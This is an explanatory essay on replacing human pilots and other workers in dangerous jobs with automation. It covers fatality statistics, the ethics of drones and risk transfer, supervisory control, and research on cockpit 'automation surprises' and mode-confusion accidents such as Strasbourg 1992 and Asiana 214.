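# Replacing people with AI in dangerous jobs such as flying: the reasons, the failures and the problem of control

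## Dangerous jobs and the reasons for giving them to machines

Automation means using machines to do work that people used to do. In aviation it is almost as old as powered flight. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser that held an aeroplane level in 1914, and today an autopilot flies most of an airliner's cruise. Nearly all of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated experience. Companies and armed forces now propose to use both kinds of machine to take over some of the jobs of pilots, drivers and soldiers entirely, often because these jobs kill and injure people.

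Machines fail too, often in ways a person would not, and in many of these systems a person stays on to watch the machine and step in. Whether that person can step in, and whether the vehicle then obeys, has mattered a good deal.

In *Merlin CTO*, an opinion article for the magazine Fortune, Burns (2026) lists crop-dusting, wildfire suppression, aerial refuelling, combat search and rescue, and reconnaissance as missions that autonomous systems could take on, in some cases saving lives. Tim Burns is chief technology officer of Merlin, a company that develops software to fly aircraft, so he has a commercial interest in their adoption.

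### The argument and its three versions

Set out in steps, the argument from danger runs like this:

1. The job kills or injures the people who do it.
2. A machine can do the job at least as well.
3. Giving the job to the machine does not shift a greater harm onto anyone else.
4. So the machine should do the job.

Premise 2 is harder to establish than it looks, because "as well" has to cover rare emergencies as well as routine work. Premise 3 extends the argument to passengers, people on the ground and other road users. The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that the workers lose nothing they would rather keep and that no cheaper remedy, such as better training or a device that warns of power lines, would be enough.

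People use the argument for three different claims. In the version above, the worker is in danger, and the gain comes from getting the worker out of the vehicle. If a crop-duster with nobody aboard hits a power line, the owner loses an aircraft but no pilot is hurt. The machine does not have to fly better than the pilot did, as long as it does not come down on anyone. A system that keeps the pilot aboard protects the pilot only if it makes crashes rarer.

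Other proposals are based on the claim that the worker endangers passengers and bystanders. To protect them, the machine has to cause less harm in total than the person did, including any accidents that a person would have prevented and the machine does not.

Another argument for using machines is that workers are too few or cost too much. General William Westmoreland, a former commander of US forces in Vietnam, made this argument for armies in 1969, when he said that machines were already permitting "economy of manpower on the battlefield", as they were in factories, and that he expected more of it (quoted in Olsthoorn, 2022, *Killing from a Safe Distance*). Saving labour is not in itself a safety benefit, so the natural test is that nobody ends up worse off. Aviation regulators call this an equivalent level of safety, meaning the new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one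 it replaces.

Burns moves between these claims. His list of missions is about workers in danger, but when he says autonomous vehicles could reduce the road deaths caused by human error, he is treating drivers as the danger. He then concludes that autonomy should join pilots as a tireless extra crew member, not replace them. That may be a good idea, but it does not follow from the list of missions, because a crop-spraying pilot with an extra crew member would still be flying a few metres above a field.

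### How dangerous flying is, and for whom

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts every fatal injury at work, and its *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* lists the figures for 2024. The rates are per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers, a measure that combines part-time hours into full-time jobs.

| Occupation (United States, 2024) | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
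| Logging workers | 110.4 | 51 |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 88.8 | 24 |
| Roofers | 48.7 | 104 |
| Structural iron and steel workers | 37.8 | 14 |
| Refuse and recyclable material collectors | 37.4 | 36 |
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 36.7 | 73 |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 25.7 | 950 |
| Farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers | 19.4 | 175 |
| Firefighters | 4.0 | 26 |
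| All workers | 3.3 | 5,070 |

The total of 5,070 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). A pilot's risk of dying at work was about eleven times the average and close to a refuse collector's. Truck and delivery drivers each faced a lower risk than pilots, but thirteen times as many drivers died. The rates are approximate because the bureau estimates the number of workers partly from a sample of households, and rates for small occupations vary considerably from year to year. The rate for pilots ranged from 40.4 to 64.0 between 2012 and 2017, according to the bureau's *Fifty-nine pilots died of a fatal workplace injury in 2017* (2019).

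Pilots do very different kinds of flying, and deaths are spread unevenly among them. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives a preliminary figure of 321 deaths in US civil aviation in 2024. None involved a scheduled commercial airline, so none of that year's 73 pilot deaths can have come from an airline crash. About 300 people died aboard general aviation aircraft. The *Statistical Reviews* of the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, define general aviation as all civil flying apart from airlines, commuter services and charter. That category includes both private flyers and people at work, so its death toll is a poor measure of occupational risk. Airlines had a good year in 2024, but in January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Still, airlines worldwide had only one fatal accident for every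 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, according to the industry association's figures in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*.

Older breakdowns of pilot deaths show the same pattern. AVweb's *Flying Ranks As Most Dangerous Profession* reported from government data that 109 pilots died at work in 2004. Of these, 87 were commercial pilots, the official category for paid flying outside the airlines, and 22 were airline flight crew. Of the 59 deaths the bureau counted in 2017, 20 were in education and health services, which include flight training and air ambulances, and 22 were in transportation and warehousing, which includes both airlines and charter firms. Airline crews therefore accounted for at most 22 of that year's deaths, and probably far fewer.

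Crop-spraying is especially dangerous. Pilots fly low and fast, turn sharply and sometimes land in fields. Suarez (2000), in *Flying Too High*, counted 84 crop-spraying pilots among the 853 pilots who died in crashes at work between 1992 and 1998. In a third of that industry's crashes, the aircraft had hit a power line, a tree or a tower. The true share may be higher, because the records gave no cause for about half the crashes. In 2016 crop-spraying accounted for 40 of 65 accidents to commercial aeroplanes outside the airlines and 13 of the 20 fatal ones, according to the *28th Joseph T. Nall Report* (2019) from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's Air Safety Institute. Flying for work is also dangerous in Alaska. The state had 36% of all US commuter and air taxi accidents between 1990 and 2015, and 76 civilian pilots died at work there between 2000 and 2015, about five a year,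 according to the government summary *Aviation Safety Research Program*.

Danger to the worker is a good reason to automate crop-spraying, remote flying in places like Alaska, and much military flying. It is a weaker reason to automate flight instruction because, although instructors die too, their job is to sit beside a student. It hardly applies to the airlines, so anyone who wants to take pilots out of airliners has to argue that pilots endanger the passengers or cost too much.

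Flying can also become safer with human pilots still in the cockpit. The US aviation regulator's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (FAA, 2025) gives 0.83 fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours in general aviation for fiscal 2017 and an estimated 0.68 for fiscal 2024, the lowest since the agency began tracking the rate in 2009. The decline was uneven, with rates of 0.95 in 2019 and 0.90 in 2022, but a machine pilot's safety has to be compared with the rate human pilots are likely to reach as well as their current rate.

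### "Dull, dirty and dangerous"

Robotics researchers often describe the work that machines should take over as "dull, dirty and dangerous". In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) examined 919 peer-reviewed papers from 1980 to 2024 that contain the phrase. Only 80 (8.7%) named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer, and only 25 (2.7%) defined any of the three words. About a fifth cited a source for the idea, and drone papers made up the largest group of those.

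Nakajima and colleagues use a definition of dangerous work from occupational health, which covers jobs or tasks that result in injury or risk of harm. They warn against ranking jobs on one year's figures. Elephant trainers are so few that a handful of deaths would put them at the top of the list, yet in most years none die. Nonfatal injuries are harder to count than deaths because workers may be afraid to report them or unable to afford time off, and some studies estimate that official databases miss as many as 70% of them. Records of pilots' deaths are probably among the more complete, since an aircraft crash is hard to overlook.

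In their review, Nakajima and colleagues also cite a good deal of evidence against researchers' tendency to assume that nobody would choose such jobs. Workers value autonomy, colleagues and variety, and people in stigmatised trades often take pride in their work. The review's detailed example is refuse collection, where the US injury rate is 3.6 times the national average. Safety officials recommend trucks with a mechanical side arm, which spare the collectors' backs, but they need only one worker, who sits in the cab with a joystick and no longer has a crew to talk to.

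One reply is that liking a job is different from liking its hazards. A refuse collector may miss the crew without missing the back injuries, and a designer who asks first can sometimes remove the injuries and keep the crew, though on a refuse truck this takes effort. Another reply applies where the worker endangers other people. A driver's attachment to driving carries little weight against the life of a person on the crossing, whereas a crop-spraying pilot who knows the risks and wants to go on flying has a much better claim to a say. A firm that wants to automate crop-spraying would do well to ask the pilots about it, including which parts of the work they would gladly give up.

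### The principle of unnecessary risk

The most exact moral statement of the case comes from military ethics. In 2010 Bradley Strawser, a philosopher later at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that armed forces have a duty to use drones where they can. His premise is what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in full. Suppose that X orders Y to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, X must then choose a means that

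- does not violate the demands of justice,
- does not make the world worse, and
- does not expose Y to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no less risky means could.

Strawser concludes that commanders must use drones in justified missions because drones protect their pilots, unless that protection stops the pilots from acting justly.

The principle applies only when the goal is good, so it can't be used to defend an unjust war. The duty falls on whoever gives the order, which carries over easily to an employer but less easily to a self-employed pilot who decides for himself what to risk. The drones Strawser discusses are flown remotely by human pilots, so the argument supports moving the person out of harm's way. Showing that software should make the decisions requires a further argument, because remote control already meets the condition about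 risk to Y.

The main objection is that the risk shifts to bystanders. Olsthoorn cites the sociologist Martin Shaw, who calls this risk transfer. In the Kosovo war of 1999, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. The political philosopher Michael Walzer concludes from such cases that soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, and accept some danger to themselves.

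Olsthoorn argues that drones can remove the trade-off between the pilot's safety and that of civilians. With nobody aboard, a drone can fly lower and slower than a manned aircraft and send back detailed pictures, so its operators may be better able to tell fighters from civilians. If that is right, insisting on a manned aircraft would put both the pilot and civilians at greater risk merely to prove the pilot's courage. He thinks restraint in the use of violence defines a soldier better than acceptance of risk does.

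He also concedes the point that seems to me hardest to answer, which is about what the drone replaces.

A drone may well kill fewer civilians than a manned aircraft on the same mission. But governments also send drones to places where they would never send a pilot, such as Pakistan and Yemen, and there the alternative was often no attack. Civil aviation has a milder form of this problem. If uncrewed flights are cheaper, operators will fly more of them, and people on the ground could face more risk over a year even though each flight is safer. Assessing premise 3 therefore requires counting total harm, including harm from the extra flights.

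### What accident counts leave out

People who argue that the worker is the source of danger usually cite a percentage. Suarez quotes the FAA as finding that pilots were a cause or contributing factor in 77% of accidents and 83% of fatal ones. Those figures come from an FAA document on general aviation, so they do not describe airlines. The AOPA Air Safety Institute classed a similar share of commercial aeroplane accidents in 2016, 78.1%, as pilot-related. Burns goes further and attributes nearly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States to human error, which is roughly the country's total.

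Part of the trouble is how crashes are classified. If a pilot misreads a badly designed display, an investigator can attribute the crash to either the pilot or the display. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that people who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish because the figures were hard to interpret.

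The larger flaw would remain even if every classification were correct. Accident counts record what operators got wrong and leave out the accidents they prevented. Let *A* be the number of accidents in some amount of flying and *h* the share that pilots cause. Let *S* be the number of further accidents that pilots prevent, *r* the share of those that a machine would also prevent, and *N* the number of new accidents that the machine causes by itself. If the machine makes none of the pilots' mistakes, the number of accidents after the change is

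(1 − *h*)*A* + (1 − *r*)*S* + *N*

and this is lower than *A* only if (1 − *r*)*S* + *N* is less than *hA*. Take *h* as 0.77, suppose generously that *N* is zero, and let the machine handle 99 of every 100 situations that pilots now rescue. The change still makes flying more dangerous if pilots prevent more than 77 accidents for each one that happens. Accident databases supply *A* and *h*, and are silent on *S*.

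Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give a reason to think that *S* is large. Designers work from an idea of how a job goes, but the job never goes quite like that, so people make up the difference by adjusting what they do. In one of their examples, operating theatre staff had to reconfigure a new monitor before every heart operation to make it usable. They argue that systems mostly work because of this variability, which safety research has tended to treat as a defect. Their evidence shows that such adjustments exist and matter, but does not quantify them.

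In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, the crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Burns cites the flight because the crew apparently never pressed the switch that seals the aircraft for a landing on water, and he is right that they had more to do than they had time for. But a table of accidents counts the flight as one wrecked airliner and leaves out the lives the crew saved.

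The 77% figure does not show whether pilots or machines are safer. It is least informative for airlines, where accidents are so rare that losing even a few of the rescues pilots make would outweigh the benefit of removing all their errors. Crop-spraying has many more accidents to prevent, and taking the pilot out of the aircraft protects them even if it crashes.

### Supervising a machine

Most proposals keep a person somewhere in the system. Engineers call the usual arrangement supervisory control. The machine does the task, while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did much to develop the idea, divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A pilot flying by hand continually moves the controls, sees how the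 aircraft responds and corrects, while a pilot supervising an autopilot enters an altitude and checks that the aircraft gets there.

"Automated" can mean many things in such an arrangement. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a widely used way of being more precise in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They separate four types of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. For a crop-duster, these would be detecting a wire ahead, working out that the aircraft will hit it, deciding to climb, and climbing. Each function can be automated to a different degree. For decisions and actions they use a ten-level scale, which Sheridan had first worked out with William Verplank in the 1970s:

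| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
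| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

If the person is distracted or confused, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advise designers to choose a level by first considering how it affects the person, including their workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. They are wary of high levels of automation for risky decisions when a person may have to take over.

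Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained why taking over is so hard. She wrote about conventional automatic control, mainly in process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from flight decks. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever is possible and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too difficult to automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

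Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After watching an automated process for long enough, the expert performs like the novice. Knowledge fades in the same way. Yet operators are likely to have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn them.

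The operator also needs a picture of what the process is doing now. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to build this picture. Someone who has only been watching is what engineers call "out of the loop", and if they must act at once, they have very little information to go on.

People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

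A person supervising the machine cannot verify its decisions as it makes them, because the designer installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The supervisor can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge was writing about computers whose rules engineers could state in full. A learned system may have no such list of rules to check against, which presumably makes the supervisor's position worse.

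Operators do not always accept this. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She thought operators who kept their skills would at least know they could take over, and that without those skills they had one of the worst kinds of job, one that is boring but carries responsibility. Her remedies include some hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

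She recommends that a plant shut down automatically when something fails, if it can do so cheaply. She gives an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that must be stabilised instead. Where a failure leaves a person only seconds to respond, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the system.

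## Airbus A320 pilots and the study of automation surprises

Bainbridge took most of her examples from process plants, but by the late 1980s many airline pilots were doing similar supervisory work. Computers could fly aircraft such as the Boeing 757, the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus A320 for nearly the whole route. Pilots called these "glass cockpit" aircraft because screens had replaced many of the old dials. Earl Wiener, who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for NASA, found that about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it still surprised them. The questions he heard most often were what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

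Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for such events, in which an automatic system does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. Usually the system is following its rules correctly, but the pilot has a different idea of what those rules are or which of them apply at that moment.

### Flight management systems and modes

A flight management system is the set of computers that plans a flight and steers the aircraft along it, following rules that engineers wrote by hand. Pilots use a keyboard with a small screen to enter the route in advance, including the altitudes and speeds they want. When an air traffic controller asks for a quick change, pilots can instead dial a single heading, speed, altitude or rate of climb into a panel below the windscreen.

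Pilots also have to choose a mode, a setting that determines the system's goal and how it responds to a given input. On the 737-300, vertical speed mode holds the rate of climb or descent the pilot dialled in. Level change mode takes the aircraft to a new altitude at a target airspeed, and vertical navigation mode calculates a whole descent from the programmed route. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways for a pilot to change altitude.

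Some mode changes happen without a command from the pilot. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding that altitude. It also switches modes to protect the aircraft. On the 737-300, if a pilot in vertical speed mode selects a climb so steep that the airspeed falls too far, the system reverts to level change mode to keep the speed safe, and the rate of climb can change abruptly. A few letters on the main flight display show which mode is active.

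### What 737 pilots knew about their aircraft

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, of Ohio State University, studied 737-300 pilots in three ways. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Since only 15% replied, pilots who had trouble with the automation may be overrepresented.

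Thirty-eight of the pilots' reports concerned how the computer calculates a descent, and 28 concerned mode changes the pilot had not commanded. In one case, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but they never corrected the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the crew started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, and the aircraft sped up to its maximum permitted speed.

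Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews in fifteen simulator sessions as they trained for the 737-300. Most crews had mastered the basic operations after the first few sessions, but later they struggled to apply what they knew. A pilot could describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off and still be unable to work out what it would do in an abandoned one.

For the third study, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of flying the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built awkward situations into the flight and questioned the pilots along the way. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The unusual situations went much worse:

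- Before take-off, the researchers asked how the pilots would abandon it at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 left out a necessary step, disconnecting the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots it pushes the levers forward again after the pilot has pulled them back.
- Asked how to leave the automatic approach mode close to the runway, as a pilot might have to do to avoid another aircraft, seven knew no method at all. Another seven mixed methods that work with ones that do not.
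- During the approach the researchers switched off the simulated radio beam that guides the aircraft down. The matching symbols vanished from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.
- Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to engage a mode that would act on it. Two of the 14 experienced pilots did so.

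Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilots had poor mode awareness, the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. They attributed this to gaps in the pilots' understanding of the system and to displays that did little to reveal those gaps. Some pilots were unaware of the gaps, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The take-off question tested only pilots' knowledge, and some argued that in a real take-off they would have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. A quick test of 20 volunteers on a part-task trainer cannot settle this or show how often line pilots get into trouble. But it does show that experienced pilots can fly a system competently for years without understanding parts of it that they would need in an emergency.

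### From the 737 to the A320

The A320 takes more actions by itself than the 737-300, and its systems are more closely linked. The two researchers therefore collected accounts of surprises from A320 pilots, asked them how they monitored the automation, and then ran a full-mission simulation of the aircraft. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to step in too late, or not at all, more often, and the researchers thought the A320's greater autonomy and more closely linked systems might be the cause.

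Sarter and Woods had already explained why this might happen. With a simple device such as a word processor, a mode error has an effect only when the user does something wrong. An aircraft that can carry out a long sequence of actions alone may go wrong while the pilot does nothing, and the pilot's mistake is then the failure to intervene.

Sarter and Woods give the example of an A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in "open descent", a mode that sets the engines to idle and controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within about 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods believed the pilot had done this without realising how close he was. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover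 from idle.

### How a surprise develops

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) identify three conditions that make a surprise most likely: the system acts when the user has not just given it a command, the user has an incomplete or mistaken picture of how the system works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

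All three can arise in an ordinary climb. As the aircraft nears its selected altitude, the system automatically switches to a mode for capturing it. A controller then asks for a different altitude, slightly below the aircraft's present height. The pilot dials it in as usual, but the capture mode does not act on the new number, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. Only a few letters on a screen show that the mode has changed, so the pilot probably finds out from the altimeter.

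Woods and Sarter say this kind of late discovery is typical. Crews generally notice the aircraft's behaviour rather than the display that would have warned them, so they may have little time to recover.

In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 surprises that US airline crews had reported to a national safety database in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic control noticed before the crew in 63% of the cases where an aircraft strayed off course. More than half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, when pilots have the most to do and controllers often change their instructions.

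Trippe and Mauro could determine the origin of 213 surprises. Pilots' own actions led to 140 of these, but in 73 of the 140 the pilots were trying to carry out a controller's instruction. Crews choose whether to report a surprise, so the figures cover only those that pilots thought worth reporting and cannot be used to calculate a rate per flight.

Gaps in pilots' understanding of automation have also persisted. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written accounts of automation surprises and asked what had caused them. The 178 pilots who gave usable answers each saw three of five scenarios.

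| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam that lines it up with the runway | 83% |
| Kept climbing after a late change of altitude | 49% |
| Failed to turn immediately after take-off | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits in a programmed descent | 21% |

The easiest scenario was the one that would also have troubled a pilot flying by hand, because an aircraft that meets the beam at too sharp an angle overshoots it under manual or automatic control. The hardest scenarios depended on calculations that the computer does not show. Flying experience made no measurable difference, even though the captains averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft.

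### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg. The crew had planned to land on runway 23, but this would have meant a delay, so they accepted an approach to runway 05. By then they were very close to the point where that approach began, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*. The captain had flown the type for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The aircraft descended far too steeply and hit high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile. Of the 96 people aboard, 87 died, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

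A320 pilots use the same knob and small window to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed, and a push-button switches between the two modes. Johnson and Pritchett (1995) explain in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* that both numbers had two digits on the original panel. A pilot who wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees and a pilot who wanted to descend at 3,300 feet per minute would both have dialled in a minus sign and two threes.

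At a given speed over the ground, the rate of descent is that speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. An aircraft flying at 145 knots covers about 14,700 feet a minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.058, which gives a descent of about 850 feet per minute. The other reading of the same digits is almost four times as steep:

| At 145 knots | Angle mode, 3.3 degrees | Vertical speed mode, 3,300 ft/min |
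|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | about 850 ft/min | 3,300 ft/min |
| Angle of descent | 3.3 degrees | about 12.7 degrees |
| Height lost per nautical mile | about 350 ft | about 1,370 ft |

The flight fits the second column fairly well. In *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the research group RVS puts the start of the descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. Two miles later, the aircraft struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, when it should have been at about 4,300. Johnson and Pritchett estimate that the crew had about 47 seconds to notice the problem.

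Despite this match, nobody has established that the crew confused the modes, although it is a plausible explanation. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), which contains the French commission of investigation's findings, gives no definitive account of how the steep descent came about, as RVS notes. A finding quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* does not rule out a failure of the control panel itself. According to the same finding, the design of the mode controls could have contributed to the accident and tended to make certain errors more likely.

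Other A320 crews had made the same mistake before and survived. Johnson and Pritchett describe approaches to Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 in which the pilots intended a three-degree descent but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. At Gatwick, the pilot broke off the approach after a ground proximity alarm went off; the Air Inter aircraft had no such alarm.

Johnson and Pritchett then tested whether pilots would catch the error. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and were told only that the test concerned landing in poor visibility. They looked mainly through a head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the window that showed speed and height but not the autopilot's mode. On the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as co-pilot secretly selected a descent of 3,200 feet per minute instead of 3.2 degrees.

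One pilot spotted the problem at once and asked for the mode to be corrected. Another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more took over only about 500 feet above the ground, after losing more height than the aircraft at Strasbourg, and the other four flew into the ground. The rate of descent had worried all 12. Some asked for air brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which would have been sensible in the mode they thought the aircraft was in. Only two noticed the letters showing the mode, and only after they had acted.

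None of the 12 participants had flown an A320 or used a head-up display before, and a real co-pilot might have spoken up. The experimenter also chose the wrong mode for them, so the test does not measure how often pilots would make that error. But the result makes it more plausible that two competent pilots could watch an alarming descent for 47 seconds without working out the cause.

### San Francisco, 2013

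Automatic throttles also have modes, and one of them contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777. The radio beam for vertical guidance was out of service, so the crew were judging the approach largely by eye, and they were too high.

To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change. The altitude set in the panel was 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, so the system began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called "hold", which leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control the speed. The captain believed the automatic throttle was still controlling the speed, which fell more than 30 knots below the 137 knots the crew had chosen. The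 aircraft struck the sea wall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

The case contains every part of the mechanism that Woods and Sarter describe. The captain's own action indirectly changed the throttle's mode, he misunderstood what the throttle would do, and the display showed the change in a single word. But the NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their failure to watch the airspeed, although the three pilots in the cockpit had a working airspeed display in front of them. It treated the complexity of the automation, and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it, as contributing factors.

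### How common surprises are, and what causes them

We can learn little about ordinary flights from accidents such as these. Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about surprises in routine operations, and reported in *Automation surprise* that each pilot had about three a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the same data in *Models of Automation Surprise* to estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. About 90% of the events in the survey did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

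De Boer and Dekker also used the survey to compare two explanations of automation surprises. The first, from Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, is that pilots grow complacent, expecting the automation to work and checking it poorly. The second is that pilots are trying to make sense of a complicated system with imperfect knowledge, and are surprised when events stop fitting their understanding of it. The survey was meant to challenge the first explanation, though it is sometimes taken as a challenge to mode confusion. De Boer and Dekker prefer the second, which is close to the explanation Sarter and Woods had given.

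Three of the study's findings were evidence against the complacency model. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not reduced their trust in the automation, whereas the model predicts that even one failure can reduce trust considerably. In 89% of cases, the pilots said they had discovered the problem themselves, without being alerted by an alarm or a colleague. When asked about causes, they named wrong inputs and lack of knowledge more often than excessive trust.

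The last of these is weaker than it looks. Pilots mentioned excessive trust or complacency 38 times. De Boer and Dekker give this as 12% of the 315 causes mentioned, but it would be 21% of the 180 events. By far the most common answer, given for 63% of events, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count this as misunderstanding because, they argue, aircraft systems rarely fail. They are probably right about many cases, but Trippe and Mauro traced 24% of the surprises they studied to the automatic flight system or other equipment.

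Self-reports are also a poor way to detect complacency, since a pilot who was not checking may never learn what they missed. UC San Diego's *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft* found that pilots' attitudes to automation followed the beliefs they share with other pilots more closely than their own experience with it. The survey is good evidence that surprises are common and mostly harmless, but its evidence against complacency as an explanation is suggestive at best. The two explanations can both be true of the same pilot.

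### Displays and training

Airbus changed the A320's panel to show vertical speed as four digits, which removes the coincidence behind the Strasbourg theory. The change clearly helps a pilot who looks at the panel, but most pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment were looking elsewhere. Half of them suggested more distinctive mode labels, and half wanted the mode shown on the head-up display, though some of these worried about clutter. Johnson and Pritchett themselves proposed showing the commanded angle or vertical speed on the same scale as the actual one, so that pilots could see a mismatch at a glance.

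Newer mode displays have had some success in simulators. When 12 pilots and eight aerospace engineers tried a redesigned one, they could read it in shorter glances and reported less workload. These results do not show whether they would also have caught a wrong mode sooner. Trippe and Mauro want displays that predict where the aircraft will go under its current instructions, because most existing displays do not make a programming error obvious until the aircraft has left its intended path.

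An alarm that responds to danger, whatever its cause, avoids much of the difficulty. The ground alarm at Gatwick worked without the pilot having to know which mode the autopilot was in. But a ground alarm is a last defence, and it doesn't help with the many surprises that happen far from the ground.

Sarter and Woods thought the most direct remedy was fewer and simpler modes, but they recognised that manufacturers have to satisfy airlines with different wishes. Trippe and Mauro expect that arrival procedures with fewer late changes would prevent a substantial number of surprises, since so many begin with a controller's instruction.

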